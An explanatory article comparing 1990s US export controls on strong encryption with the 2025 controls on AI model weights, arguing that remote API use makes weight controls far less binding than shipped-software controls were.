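# Export controls on shipped encryption and on AI model weights when the model can be used remotely

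## What was controlled in each case, and how do export controls work?

Export controls are laws that govern which goods, programs and technical knowledge may leave a country, where they may go and who may receive them. In the 1990s the United States used them to restrict strong encryption, meaning software and devices that make a message unreadable to anyone without the key. In January 2025 it wrote a similar restriction for model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Both restrictions stop a company from sending a file abroad without permission, but a foreigner without the file was far worse off in 1996 than in 2025, because an AI model can be used remotely.

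In 1996, American software companies often made two versions of a product, one with strong encryption and one with weak. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, gave customers in the United States 128-bit keys and most customers elsewhere 40-bit keys, which are far easier to guess. A law firm in São Paulo that wanted to encrypt its correspondence could lawfully get the weak version. To sell it the strong one, an American company would need a license from the State Department, which handled encryption under the same rules as weapons. The firm could look for a strong program written outside the United States. It could not use an American program running in the United States, because it needed to encrypt its letters before they left the office.

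In the summer of 2025, a software company in the same city could use a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of the day, without a license. It could open an account with an American developer, send questions over the internet and get answers in seconds. The only thing it couldn't get was the file of weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Under its January 2025 rule, BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to any application to send that file to Brazil, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS never enforced the rule, but this made little difference to the Brazilian company because the developer did not intend to hand over the file anyway.

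### How an export control works

An export license is government permission for a particular transaction. About 95 percent of the items exported from the United States do not need one, according to the International Trade Administration's guide *U.S. Export Licenses*. Whether a sale needs a license depends on what the item is, which country it is going to, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The exporter has to work this out itself. It classifies its product, checks the buyer against the government's lists of restricted parties, and is responsible for any mistakes.

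Several agencies issue licenses. The State Department controls weapons and military services listed on the US Munitions List. BIS controls most of what remains under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which now rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Treasury runs financial sanctions, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls exports of reactor equipment. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes from the EAR any item that the State Department alone controls. Moving a technology from the State Department's list to BIS's, as President Clinton did with encryption, therefore changes which office decides and how strict that office tends to be.

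BIS keeps its own list, the Commerce Control List, and each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS's *Commerce Control List* explains that the first character gives one of ten broad categories and the letter after it gives one of five product groups, including D for software and E for technology, which means technical know-how. Encryption software is 5D002 because category 5 includes information security. In January 2025, BIS created 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Category 4 is computers, and the E means that BIS classified the weights as technology rather than software.

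BIS attaches license requirements to entries on the list, and those requirements usually vary by country. A company may be free to send an item to Canada but need a license to send it to China. Products under BIS's authority that have no entry are classified as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a license, though some buyers or uses may require one.

ECRA also lets BIS impose a license requirement privately, by writing to a company that certain transfers need a license. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters often come before a public rule on the same subject.

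BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines "export" to include any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner, such as emailing a file abroad or carrying a laptop out of the country in a suitcase. Releasing controlled technology or source code (the text of a program as programmers write it) to a foreign person in the United States also counts, as a "deemed export". The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* adds that the release is treated as an export to that person's home country, and that the rule does not apply to permanent residents. If a company in Seattle lets an engineer from India on a temporary visa read controlled source code, it has legally exported that code to India. This part of the current definition exempts object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs and people don't normally read.

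Encryption was controlled more strictly. As of 2001, BIS regulations defined "export" separately for encryption software, and the definition covered both source code and object code. Under an older version of the rules, posting encryption code on a website counted as exporting it unless the person took adequate precautions against unauthorized transfers. A printed book of encryption source code is still not subject to the EAR, although the same code on a disk is.

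All of these rules apply only when something is transferred, whether it is a chip, a file or the contents of a program. They are item controls, as opposed to access controls, which restrict who may use something that stays where it is. Export rules traditionally had little to do with access controls. BIS used to advise that a company that only provides computing capacity sends the user no commodity, software or technology, and so is outside the EAR, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

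### Encryption and the length of keys

Encryption scrambles a text using a method, which is usually public, and a key, which is a secret number. In the ordinary kind of encryption for bulk data, the recipient unscrambles the text with the same key. If the method has no flaw, someone who knows it and intercepts the message can find the key only by trying keys until one produces something readable. How long this takes depends on the key length, the number of bits in the key. A key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work.

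Because each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, a modest increase in length makes a key much harder to guess. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a machine that tries a billion keys a second (a round figure for easy arithmetic) gets through all of them in about 18 minutes. With 56 bits, the length in the US government's own encryption standard of the time, the same machine needs a little over two years. With 128 bits it needs about $10^{22}$ years, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe. Adding machines shortens these times in proportion, but no realistic number of them would make a 128-bit search practical. American officials could therefore control the strength of exported encryption by limiting key length. A 40-bit key protected a foreign customer from a nosy colleague but not from an intelligence agency.

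### Weights, and two ways to use them from a distance

A modern AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, which can occupy thousands of specialized chips for months, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model gives good answers, and then they are fixed. Running the finished model to get an answer, called inference, takes far less computing than training but still more than most office computers can supply. The weights are just a file, and a trillion of them, at one byte each, fit on a one-terabyte drive the size of a phone. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model without the developer's involvement. Some developers let anyone download their weights (open-weight models), and others keep them private (closed-weight models).

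A foreigner can use a closed model without having its weights, either through a chat website or through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. The requests and answers cross the border, while the weights stay on the provider's computers.

An API customer uses the provider's model, but a customer who rents compute pays for time on chips in someone else's data center and decides what to run there, such as an open-weight model or a training run for a new model. This matters for export controls because advanced chips are themselves controlled items. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips in the mid-2020s, but it appeared that they could rent time on those chips in other countries. Demand for the chips then grew in China's neighbors.

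### The dates

The encryption rules loosened over the 1990s.

- Into the 1990s, the State Department kept encryption on the Munitions List, so a company that wanted to sell a strong encryption program abroad needed the kind of license that an arms maker needs.
- In 1992, the State Department agreed to pass mass-market programs on to the Commerce Department's lighter rules after a quick review, on condition that their keys had no more than 40 bits.
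- On November 15, 1996, Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department, and the department put the change into the EAR on December 30.
- On January 14, 2000, the Commerce Department began to let companies export retail encryption products of any key length to nearly every country after a single technical review.

The AI rules have had a shorter and less orderly history.

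- In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which created ECCN 4E091 and gave companies until May 15 to comply.
- On May 13, 2025, two days before that deadline, BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would withdraw the whole framework and that its officials would not enforce it.
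- On June 12, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced that it was disabling two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the government had ordered it to cut off every foreign national, under an order whose text and legal basis the government had not published when Just Security wrote about it.
- On November 19, 2026, a BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect, which requires licenses for advanced chips bound for data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and which also deleted 4E091, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes.

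The control on weights was therefore in the regulations for 22 months without anyone having to obey it. Encryption exporters had to comply with their controls for years, which left a long record of lost sales, lawsuits and workarounds. No such record exists for weights, so what the control would have done has to be inferred from how the technology works and from what happened under related rules.

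BIS controlled model weights in January 2025 because it worried that advanced models could help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons, support offensive cyber operations and assist in mass surveillance. One of its examples was a model that gives a would-be weapon maker protocols and troubleshooting advice. But a customer abroad can get that advice by using the model remotely, without ever having the weights. In 1996, the São Paulo law firm could not use American encryption without a copy of the American program, so controlling the program also controlled its use. Controlling an AI model's weights does not control remote use in this way, which raises the question of what the control achieves.

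## Why did encryption have to be on the user's machine when an AI model does not?

Encryption keeps a message from everyone except the sender and the recipient. Suppose the São Paulo law firm of 1996 had found an American company willing to encrypt its letters on a server in Virginia. The firm sends a letter over the internet to the server, which encrypts it with a 128-bit key and forwards it to a client in Lisbon. The letter travels from São Paulo to Virginia as readable text, so the company that runs the server can read it, and so can anyone who taps the line. The firm could encrypt the letter for the first leg, but it would then need a strong encryption program in São Paulo, because an eavesdropper will attack the weaker leg. If it used the 40-bit edition that American companies could lawfully export, the letter would be no safer than if the firm had used that program alone, without the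 server.

The client in Lisbon also has to decrypt the letter on his own computer, because if a server did it, the readable text would have to travel from the server to him. He needs the right key and a program that uses the same encryption method as the sender's. Both people therefore need compatible programs, and if one program is weak, the encryption is weaker for both. An American lawyer with 128-bit software had to drop to 40 bits to correspond with a foreigner who had only the export edition.

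Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) had already made a general version of this argument in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They argued that only the programs at the two ends of a network can do certain jobs completely, and gave encryption as an example. If the network does the encrypting, users must trust it with the keys, the message is readable on the destination computer before it reaches the program it is meant for, and that program must still check that the message is genuine. Encrypting in the programs at each end solves all three problems.

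"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" allows one use for encryption inside the network. An organization may want to encrypt everything that leaves its machines so that a careless or disloyal user can't leak secrets. This encryption serves the network's operator, so the operator can safely hold the keys. The argument for putting encryption on the user's machine therefore depends on the user wanting to keep the operator out.

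### Encrypted mail in a web browser

Hushmail looked like an exception. In May 1999, Hush Communications began testing it as a free email service with strong encryption that, like Hotmail, worked in any web browser. A person in Brazil could apparently use it without installing anything.

*HushMail* (Dawson, 1999), a launch notice posted to a cryptography mailing list, explained that Hushmail's encryption ran in a Java applet, a small program that the browser downloads and runs on the user's own computer. The applet encrypted each email before it left the machine, and another copy decrypted it at the other end, so both correspondents needed Hushmail accounts. Downloading an applet transfers software just as mailing a disk does, and Hush got around the American export rules by having programmers outside the United States write it. The company's chief executive wanted Hushmail to work with other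 encryption programs too, but lacked the technical resources, which Dawson took to mean offshore programmers. Eight months after the notice, the Commerce Department freed retail encryption of any key length for export.

Hush did keep each user's private key, which decrypts the user's mail, on its server in Canada, locked with a passphrase. In *Web-Based Encrypted E-Mail*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) considered both the passphrase and the applet weak points. A user who downloads the applet cannot tell whether it is the right one, and a doctored copy could do many kinds of damage. A second program to check the applet wouldn't help, because the user would have to trust that program too. Schneier still called Hushmail a reasonable attempt, though he preferred PGP, which people install themselves.

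ZipLip, one of the rivals that Schneier reviewed, was closer to the imaginary server in Virginia. The sender passed a message to ZipLip's website over the browser's encrypted connection, and the recipient collected it over another. Any further encryption was optional. Schneier considered the server a major target for attackers, partly because many of the messages on it would be readable.

Hushmail later offered encryption on its server. According to The Register's *Hushmail open to Feds with court orders* (2007), the company introduced this option in 2006 because some users found the applet slow and annoying. The option sent their passphrases to Hush. The following year, court documents from an American prosecution of alleged steroid dealers showed that Hush had handed over 12 CDs of email from three accounts, under a court order that American investigators obtained through a treaty with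 Canada. The Register cited Wired's reporting that the emails had probably been obtained through the server-side option. Brian Smith, Hush's chief technology officer, wouldn't discuss the case, but he said the option required users to put more trust in the company's servers in exchange for convenience.

People who kept the applet weren't much safer from a court order. Singel (2007), in *Hushmail To Warn Users of Law Enforcement Backdoor*, reported that Hush had updated its website to admit that a court could compel it to compromise a named user, because Hush either ran the encryption software or delivered it. Singel inferred that Hush could send that user a rogue applet that sent back the passphrase. Hush contrasted its service with PGP and GnuPG, where the user installs the software and doesn't depend on a website's owner to run it correctly.

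To shut out the operator, a user needs to run the encryption program on their own machine, from a copy that the operator can't quietly replace. An export control on shipped software can deny a foreigner such a copy. According to Hushmail's *Authentication and Encryption Design*, its webmail now encrypts on the server, which holds the user's unlocked private key in memory during a session, while its iPhone app encrypts on the phone.

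### Encryption as a cloud service

Large cloud companies now sell remote encryption. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a key management service that encrypts data sent by a customer's software, up to 4,096 bytes per request, according to *encrypt*, AWS's reference page for the command. The keys are kept in special hardware that AWS owns, and AWS says that they exist in readable form only in that hardware's temporary memory, for as long as an operation takes. Google Cloud lets customers encrypt either on their own machines or by sending the text to its service, and customers can't export keys that the service generated. This is a lot like a closed AI model, which customers can use without getting its weights.

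Encryption run by the operator works here because the customer trusts the operator. A retailer that keeps its customer database on AWS has already let AWS hold the data. The retailer wants protection from other people, such as a thief who copies a disk or an employee who shouldn't read the file. The operator can hold the keys for the same reason as in the 1984 paper's example of a network that scrambles all outgoing traffic. This arrangement would not have protected a law firm that wanted to hide its letters from the operator.

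Even customers who trust AWS usually encrypt large files with their own software. AWS's key management service can generate a fresh key and return two copies, one readable and one encrypted. The customer's software encrypts the file with the readable copy, deletes that copy and stores the encrypted one next to the file. To read the file later, it asks AWS to decrypt the key. Sending the whole file to a distant server and back would save nothing, since an ordinary laptop can encrypt it quickly and the encrypted file is about as long as the original.

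Some customers won't let AWS hold their keys. For them, AWS's *External key stores* describes an arrangement in which the keys stay in equipment the customer owns, and AWS sends its requests there. The customer can cut off AWS's access at any time. AWS advises most customers against this because the cost and the risk of outages will usually outweigh the security benefit. It recommends the arrangement for regulated work where the customer must have sole control of the keys. AWS still handles the text, because it encrypts the text with its own key before passing it on for a second encryption. A customer who wants to keep the text itself from AWS has to encrypt it before sending it, which again requires an encryption program on the customer's machine.

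### What happens in one API request

Suppose the São Paulo software company of 2025 wants a summary of a long contract. Its software sends the contract and an instruction, together called the prompt, to the provider's API over an encrypted connection. Every ordinary operating system and browser now includes strong encryption for such connections. The encryption protects the prompt from anyone between the company and the provider, but the provider's server has to decrypt it on arrival because the model works on readable text.

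The server then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chips in the data center run the tokens through the weights to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so an answer of 1,000 tokens normally takes about 1,000 rounds. The provider sends the text back over the same connection, and the company's computer unscrambles it.

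The main technical difference between the two cases is that an AI model's output is useful to the customer even if the provider sees it. When a customer has a remote model summarize a contract, the provider could read both the contract and the summary. Some customers mind this a great deal, but it doesn't make the summary any worse. If the operator of an encryption service can read a customer's message, the encryption has failed at its only job, at least for a customer who wanted to keep the operator out.

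The sizes involved make remote use convenient as well as possible. The one-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model contains $10^{12}$ bytes. A token of English averages about four characters, and a character takes one byte, so a 1,000-token answer is about 4,000 bytes, or 4 kilobytes. The file of weights is then

$$\frac{10^{12}}{4 \times 10^{3}} = 2.5 \times 10^{8}$$

or 250 million times larger than the answer. Over a connection that carries a billion bits per second, the answer takes 32 microseconds to transmit and the weights take a little over two hours.

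A two-hour transfer is not much of an obstacle to someone who wants to send the file abroad. The size matters more once the file arrives, because a computer must hold the weights in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. Nvidia's H200, a data-center chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least eight of them. An encryption program of the early 1990s could fit on a floppy disk and ran on whatever PC its owner already had. Someone who gets the weights of a large model also has to find a very expensive server, which is partly why many companies use even open-weight models through another company's API.

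### Three ways to use a model from abroad

An API user in São Paulo may not know where the model is running, but its location matters under export law. If the provider keeps the weights in Virginia, they are not exported, so an export control on them does not apply. The delay from distance gives the provider little reason to move them closer to the user. The route is roughly 8,000 kilometers long and light travels about 200,000 kilometers a second in optical fiber, so the distance adds around 40 milliseconds each way to an answer that may take several seconds to generate.

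Providers still have reasons to run models abroad. A customer's contract or national law may require its data to stay in the region, and a provider short of chips will want to use any data center it can find. The provider then copies the weights to a city such as Frankfurt or Singapore and serves local customers from there. Those customers still never receive the weights, but a terabyte of weights has left the United States. Under BIS's definition, that is an export even though the provider sent the file to its own computers.

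BIS's January 2025 rule would have applied to this second arrangement. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that 4E091 required a license to send covered weights to any country, with a presumption of denial outside a short list. A law-firm alert, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, describes an exception to individual licensing for recipients headquartered in allied and partner countries. In practice, the rule would have limited where providers could put their servers. If BIS had refused to let a provider keep its weights in Brazil, the provider could still have served Brazilian customers from Virginia, with 40 milliseconds of network delay.

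Third, a customer can rent compute and run a model it chooses. It can't run a closed American model this way because it doesn't have the weights. It can download an open-weight model, and according to Mondaq, 4E091 did not cover published weights. The entry also excluded private versions made by training a published model further, as long as the extra training stayed under $10^{25}$ operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher. It covered closed models only if their training had taken at least $10^{26}$ operations, and when BIS wrote the rule, it believed that no existing model met the entry's criteria.

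A customer with enough rented chips could train a new model past that threshold. BIS claimed authority over weights that anyone abroad produced with certain American-controlled chips, so the customer would have needed a license to send the weights from one country to another. Using the model where it was trained would not have involved a transfer, so the rule would not have restricted it.

Rented compute depends on a different controlled item, the chips, and a customer who uses them over the internet never receives one. If the data center is in the United States, the chips don't leave the country. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that companies from China and other restricted countries had been able to rent chips abroad in this way. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS's November 2026 rule on such rentals applies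 to new shipments and can also require authorization for chips already installed abroad, if the data center starts renting them to such companies.

So a control on weights would not have covered the first arrangement, would have covered the second because of something the provider did, and would have covered little of the third. None of the three requires a foreign user to obtain a closed model's weights.

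### Users who can't show their prompts to the provider

Some users do need the weights, for much the same reason that the law firm needed the encryption program. An intelligence service that wants a model to find patterns in intercepted calls has to put the calls in the prompt, and an army that wants help with a plan of attack has to describe the plan. Even over an encrypted connection, the provider can read the prompt because it decrypts it at its end, and an American provider has to obey American court orders as Hush had to obey Canadian ones. Providers also check prompts for signs of misuse, which is a separate reason for such customers to stay away. A customer that can't trust the provider has to run a model on computers it controls.

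In 2024 Microsoft set up a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on computers cut off from the internet. A Chinese intelligence service is unlikely to get the same from an American company, so a control on the weights would affect that service more than a Brazilian software company that is content with the API.

This argument is weaker when the details of the work aren't secret, which is true of a good deal of military work. A prompt reveals only what the user puts in it. An engineer at an arms manufacturer could open an account under another company's name and ask for help writing general-purpose code or translating a published paper, and the provider might notice nothing unusual. Such a user can get a lot out of the API without the weights. Users need the weights most when the prompt itself is secret. Even then, an open-weight model on their own machines may be good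 enough, in which case they don't need an American closed model.

Confidential computing, a set of features in recent processors and AI chips, could in principle let users keep their prompts from the provider without having the weights. The processor keeps a program's data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that the machine's operator can't normally read. Before sending anything, the user requests a report from the chip that identifies the software running in that area and is signed with a secret key the manufacturer built in. If the signature is valid and the software is what the user expected, the user encrypts the prompt so that only the protected area can decrypt it. The model processes the prompt there, and the provider's staff see encrypted data going in and out.

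This deals with part of Schneier's complaint about Hushmail, because the customer can find out which program it is talking to. But the customer also needs to know that the program doesn't save prompts or pass them on, so the provider has to let someone inspect it. The customer now also has to trust the company that made the chip and signed its key. This may be good enough for a Brazilian bank that worries about a nosy employee at the provider or a court order for old prompts. The Chinese intelligence service would gain little, because it would have to trust an American chip maker instead of an American AI company. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to get secrets out of such processors, sometimes by attaching equipment to the machine, and the operator of a data center has physical access to its machines.

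Another technique, fully homomorphic encryption, removes the need to trust the chip. It lets a computer work directly on encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer that only the customer can read. A provider could use it to run a model on prompts the provider could not read, but for large models it is still far too slow for ordinary use.

Confidential computing may help providers more. A provider that puts its weights in a foreign data center can use the same protected area to hide them from the data center's operators. This makes the arrangement less risky, though the weights have still crossed the border. However well a remote service hides a customer's prompts, the provider can refuse to answer them, or its government can order it to stop. An army that has the weights and its own computers avoids this risk.

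## What did the controls on shipped encryption achieve?

The encryption controls had a fair chance of working because a foreigner who wanted strong encryption in the 1990s had to obtain a program, and American companies made most of the popular ones. How far the controls succeeded depends on what officials wanted from them. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by an expert committee at Congress's request, describes two aims. Officials wanted to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption, and they wanted to know what the industry was building, which a company had to tell them if it needed an export license. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to read less and less in the long run.

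### What foreign customers could buy

The 40-bit limit came with technical conditions, which the State Department printed in a newsletter instead of a regulation. A mass-market program had to use the RC2 or RC4 encryption method and prevent users from changing how it encrypted. The much longer "public" key that two computers often use to agree on a secret key could be at most 512 bits. To check a product, the State Department sent the vendor test data and a random key, and the vendor had to return the correct encrypted result. The National Research Council's committee looked for an analysis behind the 40-bit limit and found none. It thought the limit was probably a political compromise.

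Netscape's international browser met the limit in a roundabout way. In 1995 it used RC4 with a 128-bit key, just as the American edition did, but it sent 88 of those bits over the internet unencrypted when it opened a connection. An eavesdropper could read the 88 bits and had to guess only the other 40. The number of possible keys fell by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{128}}{2^{40}} = 2^{88} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{26}$$

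The weaker 40-bit encryption took almost as much computing as 128-bit encryption, as *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) pointed out. With the international browser, the law firm in São Paulo could visit any secure website and send it a credit card number that a casual snoop couldn't read. But someone with a few dozen workstations and some time could read the number, even if the website supported 128-bit encryption.

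In January 1996 Lotus, which made the Notes program that companies used for email and shared documents, announced a different agreement with the government. Foreign customers would get 64-bit keys, but the program would encrypt 24 of those bits with a US government public key and attach the result to each message. American officials could recover the 24 bits with their private key and search for the remaining 40. Everyone else had to search all 64, which took $2^{24}$ (about 17 million) times as much work. A $10,000 machine like the one Blaze and colleagues described would find a 40-bit key in 12 minutes on average and a 64-bit key in about 390 years.

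A foreign company could therefore use Notes to keep secrets from a competitor but not from the US government. Lotus had announced the arrangement openly, but many customers apparently missed it. In 1997 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that members of the Swedish parliament and staff of the Swedish tax agency were using Notes, which caused some embarrassment in Stockholm. The Clinton administration wanted more products like this. By January 1997 it was letting companies export products with longer keys if law enforcement had a way to break the encryption, but most computer companies had refused the offer, according to The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US*.

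Banks got better terms than other users. They had long been allowed to use encryption of any strength for money transactions, and in June 1997 the Commerce Department extended this to their customers' browsers. *Netscape, 128-bit export* (1997), a press release, announced that the company could export its Communicator browser with 128-bit encryption for use with certified servers. Microsoft called its version of the scheme Server Gated Cryptography. Approved websites received a specially marked certificate, the file a site uses to prove its identity to a browser. The browser opened the connection with 40-bit encryption and switched to 128-bit when it detected the marker. In July the department let VeriSign, a company that sells certificates, issue these marked certificates to approved organizations, according to a news report that Farber (1997) passed on in *VeriSign Gets Commerce Dept OK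 For Issuance Of 128-Bit IDs*.

The São Paulo firm could now check its account at an approved bank with full-strength encryption. If it then visited a site without the special certificate, the same browser dropped back to 40 bits. Exported copies of Communicator therefore contained the strong encryption, and only a check inside the program kept the user from turning it on. *Fortify for Netscape* (McKay, 1997) offered a free patch that removed this restriction, so that the browser used 128 bits with any site that supported them. The patch also worked on the older Navigator 3. An Israeli company had announced a similar product for Navigator users in November 1996, according to *Strong Encryption for International Versions of Netscape* (Weisman, 1996). These fixes were easy for anyone who knew about them, but most people use a browser without modifying it.

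### How hard was a 40-bit key to break?

In July 1995 Hal Finney, a programmer, recorded an encrypted Netscape session containing an order form with a made-up name and address, and challenged a mailing list to decrypt it. Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, found the key by trying a little more than half of the possible keys on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* reports that another team solved the challenge independently at almost the same time. Netscape replied that the computing time was worth about $10,000, so a thief had cheaper ways to get a credit card number.

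The price soon fell. The following January, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same job in eight days on a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. If the machine lasts three years, eight days of its time cost about $600. A year later RSA Data Security, a company that sold encryption, offered $1,000 to whoever first broke a 40-bit message. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke it in just under three and a half hours using about 250 idle university machines. He announced the result the same day in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (Goldberg, 1997).

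The last column below shows how long each setup would have needed to try all 1.1 trillion keys. On average, a search finds the key halfway through.

| Date | Who | Time taken | Keys per second | Time for every key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | Doligez | 8 days | 850,000 | 15 days |
| August 1995 | about 200 volunteers | 32 hours | 4.5 million | 2.8 days |
| January 1996 | MIT student | 8 days | 830,000 | 15 days |
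| January 1997 | Goldberg | 3.5 hours | 28 million | 11 hours |

Goldberg was a little lucky, since at that speed he had tried only about a third of the keys when he found the right one.

None of these people had special hardware. Blaze and colleagues, seven well-known cryptographers and security experts, estimated what an attacker could do with it. They started from a programmable chip that cost $200, or about $400 mounted on a card, and tested 30 million keys a second. Half of all 40-bit keys is $2^{39}$, so one chip needs

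$$\frac{2^{39}}{3 \times 10^{7}} \approx 18{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

on average, or about five hours. Over a three-year life, the card would find more than 5,000 keys at about 8 cents each. With custom chips, the paper put the cost at a tenth of a cent. The arithmetic in its table is sound, although the custom-chip figures only work if each $10 chip costs about $20 once installed.

The speeds are more doubtful. Clayton thought the figures for programmable chips were optimistic, but only enough to change the required key length by a couple of bits. The paper's speeds were for DES, the government's 56-bit standard, and Netscape's RC4 takes longer to set up each key. Blaze and colleagues acknowledged that such differences could be equivalent to up to eight bits of key length. Eight bits would multiply the work by 256, raising the time on one card from five hours to 54 days and the cost from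 8 cents to about $20. At that price an eavesdropper would have to choose which messages to read, but a company's bid for a large contract would still be worth it.

Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits to resist the best-funded attackers of the day, and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that wanted looser controls, had paid for the one-day meeting that led to their paper. But Goldberg's result a year later did not depend on assumptions about chips.

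The government moved more slowly. In July 1998, a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, according to Clayton. Two months later, the White House said it would let companies export 56-bit products generally. Netscape's international editions kept 40-bit keys up to version 4.51 and then moved to 56 bits, according to SillyDog's *Which encryption level of Netscape browser do I have?*, a browser enthusiast's page. InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser* reported that after the January 2000 rules, Netscape offered 128-bit encryption to everyone, in 23 languages.

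### Screening people who downloaded strong encryption

A company that sold strong encryption as boxed software could refuse to ship it abroad, but if it offered the program on a website, it had to work out who was downloading it. In early 1996 Netscape avoided this problem by offering only its 40-bit edition online, even to Americans, who had to buy a boxed copy to get the 128-bit edition.

The rules were vague about what a website had to do. The National Research Council's committee found no formal document on the question, only a letter that the State Department had sent to a lawyer in March 1994, which described two acceptable precautions. A site could let in only computers in the United States and Canada. Or it could put the program in a directory whose name changed every few minutes and post the current name in a public file, next to a notice that the program was for American and Canadian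 use only. A foreigner could copy the name as easily as an American could, so the second option warned foreigners but didn't stop them. After December 1996, the Commerce Department's stricter rules required a site to check the address of each computer that requested the program, warn the user about export controls and get the user to acknowledge the warning.

MIT began distributing PGP, the free email encryption program, in 1994, and its site asked users whether they were American citizens, nationals or lawful permanent residents. When someone on a mailing list asked why other foreigners living in the United States were excluded, Perry (1994), in *MIT has released PGP*, answered that the State Department's rules seemed to treat giving them the program as a deemed export too. According to *Encryption Software Access*, the download page for Kermit, a program for connecting to distant computers,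 asked whether the user and the computer were both in the United States or Canada at that moment, and whether the user was an American citizen, a green-card holder or a Canadian citizen. In 1996, after months of negotiation, Netscape won permission to offer its 128-bit browser online. It asked users for their name, address, email address and telephone number, and Jeff Weinstein of Netscape said in *Netscape download requirements* (1996) that the State Department had given this check temporary approval in writing.

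Since anyone can type "yes", some sites also looked at the user's computer. MIT's server looked up the computer's name and checked its ending (Schiller, 1996, *Why can't I get PGP from MIT*). Names ending in ".edu" or ".com" passed, although a company in any country could register a ".com" name. An internet provider in New Jersey with a name ending in ".net" didn't pass until MIT added it by hand. The mailing list discussion began when a user complained that he had tried two internet providers and an account at Lockheed Martin's military aircraft division, and kept being told that he wasn't in the United States. Timothy May, a well-known member of the list, replied that the message meant that the site couldn't confirm that he was.

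According to a copy of a support note, *Unable to Download 128-Bit Version of Internet Explorer*, Microsoft's server compared the user's internet address with the official registration of the user's internet provider and refused the download if they didn't match. It could also refuse people whose office network sent their requests through a shared machine. These checks probably stopped some foreigners who made little effort to get around them, but they couldn't stop anyone with a friend in the United States or a login on an American university computer. A Netscape spokesman acknowledged this limit in Computerworld New Zealand's *netscape offers added security browser*, saying that the company couldn't prevent people from breaking the law.

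PGP was already abroad when MIT began asking downloaders questions, because someone had posted it to an internet newsgroup years earlier. The government investigated its author, Philip Zimmermann, from 1993 until January 1996 but did not charge him. Anyone abroad who had one copy could make more. A company that keeps its product on its own servers can later cut off a customer it should not have accepted, but no one could do that with a program that had been downloaded.

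### How much did the delay achieve?

The intelligence agencies could still argue for controls after PGP spread abroad, because they cared about how many people used strong encryption, and a few enthusiasts made little difference. The National Research Council's committee, discussing Zimmermann, reasoned that two copies of a good program abroad were no plausible threat but 20 million might be. An agency that intercepts large amounts of traffic can read unencrypted messages directly. Blaze and colleagues estimated that custom chips could find a 40-bit key for a tenth of a cent. At that price, the agency could read a million messages encrypted with 40-bit keys for about $1,000, but it could not read any 128-bit ones by trying every key. A default setting in a popular American program therefore mattered much more to the agencies than an obscure download.

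The committee agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. American companies made more than half of world sales of information technology. Foreign companies also sold many encryption products. A survey that critics of the controls often cited had counted 1,181 products worldwide by March 1996, including American ones. But most of the foreign products did nothing except encrypt. The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) had found no general-purpose software with built-in encryption from any manufacturer outside the United States. A busy office is much less likely to use encryption if it has to buy and learn a separate program.

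Many of the foreign products weren't very good either. The committee read manuals and brochures from the survey and found a British program that accepted a key of a single character, and a Danish one whose keys would in practice often be weaker than 40 bits. It had no reason to think that American stand-alone products were better on average. So foreign buyers had a real choice of products but couldn't easily tell which were safe.

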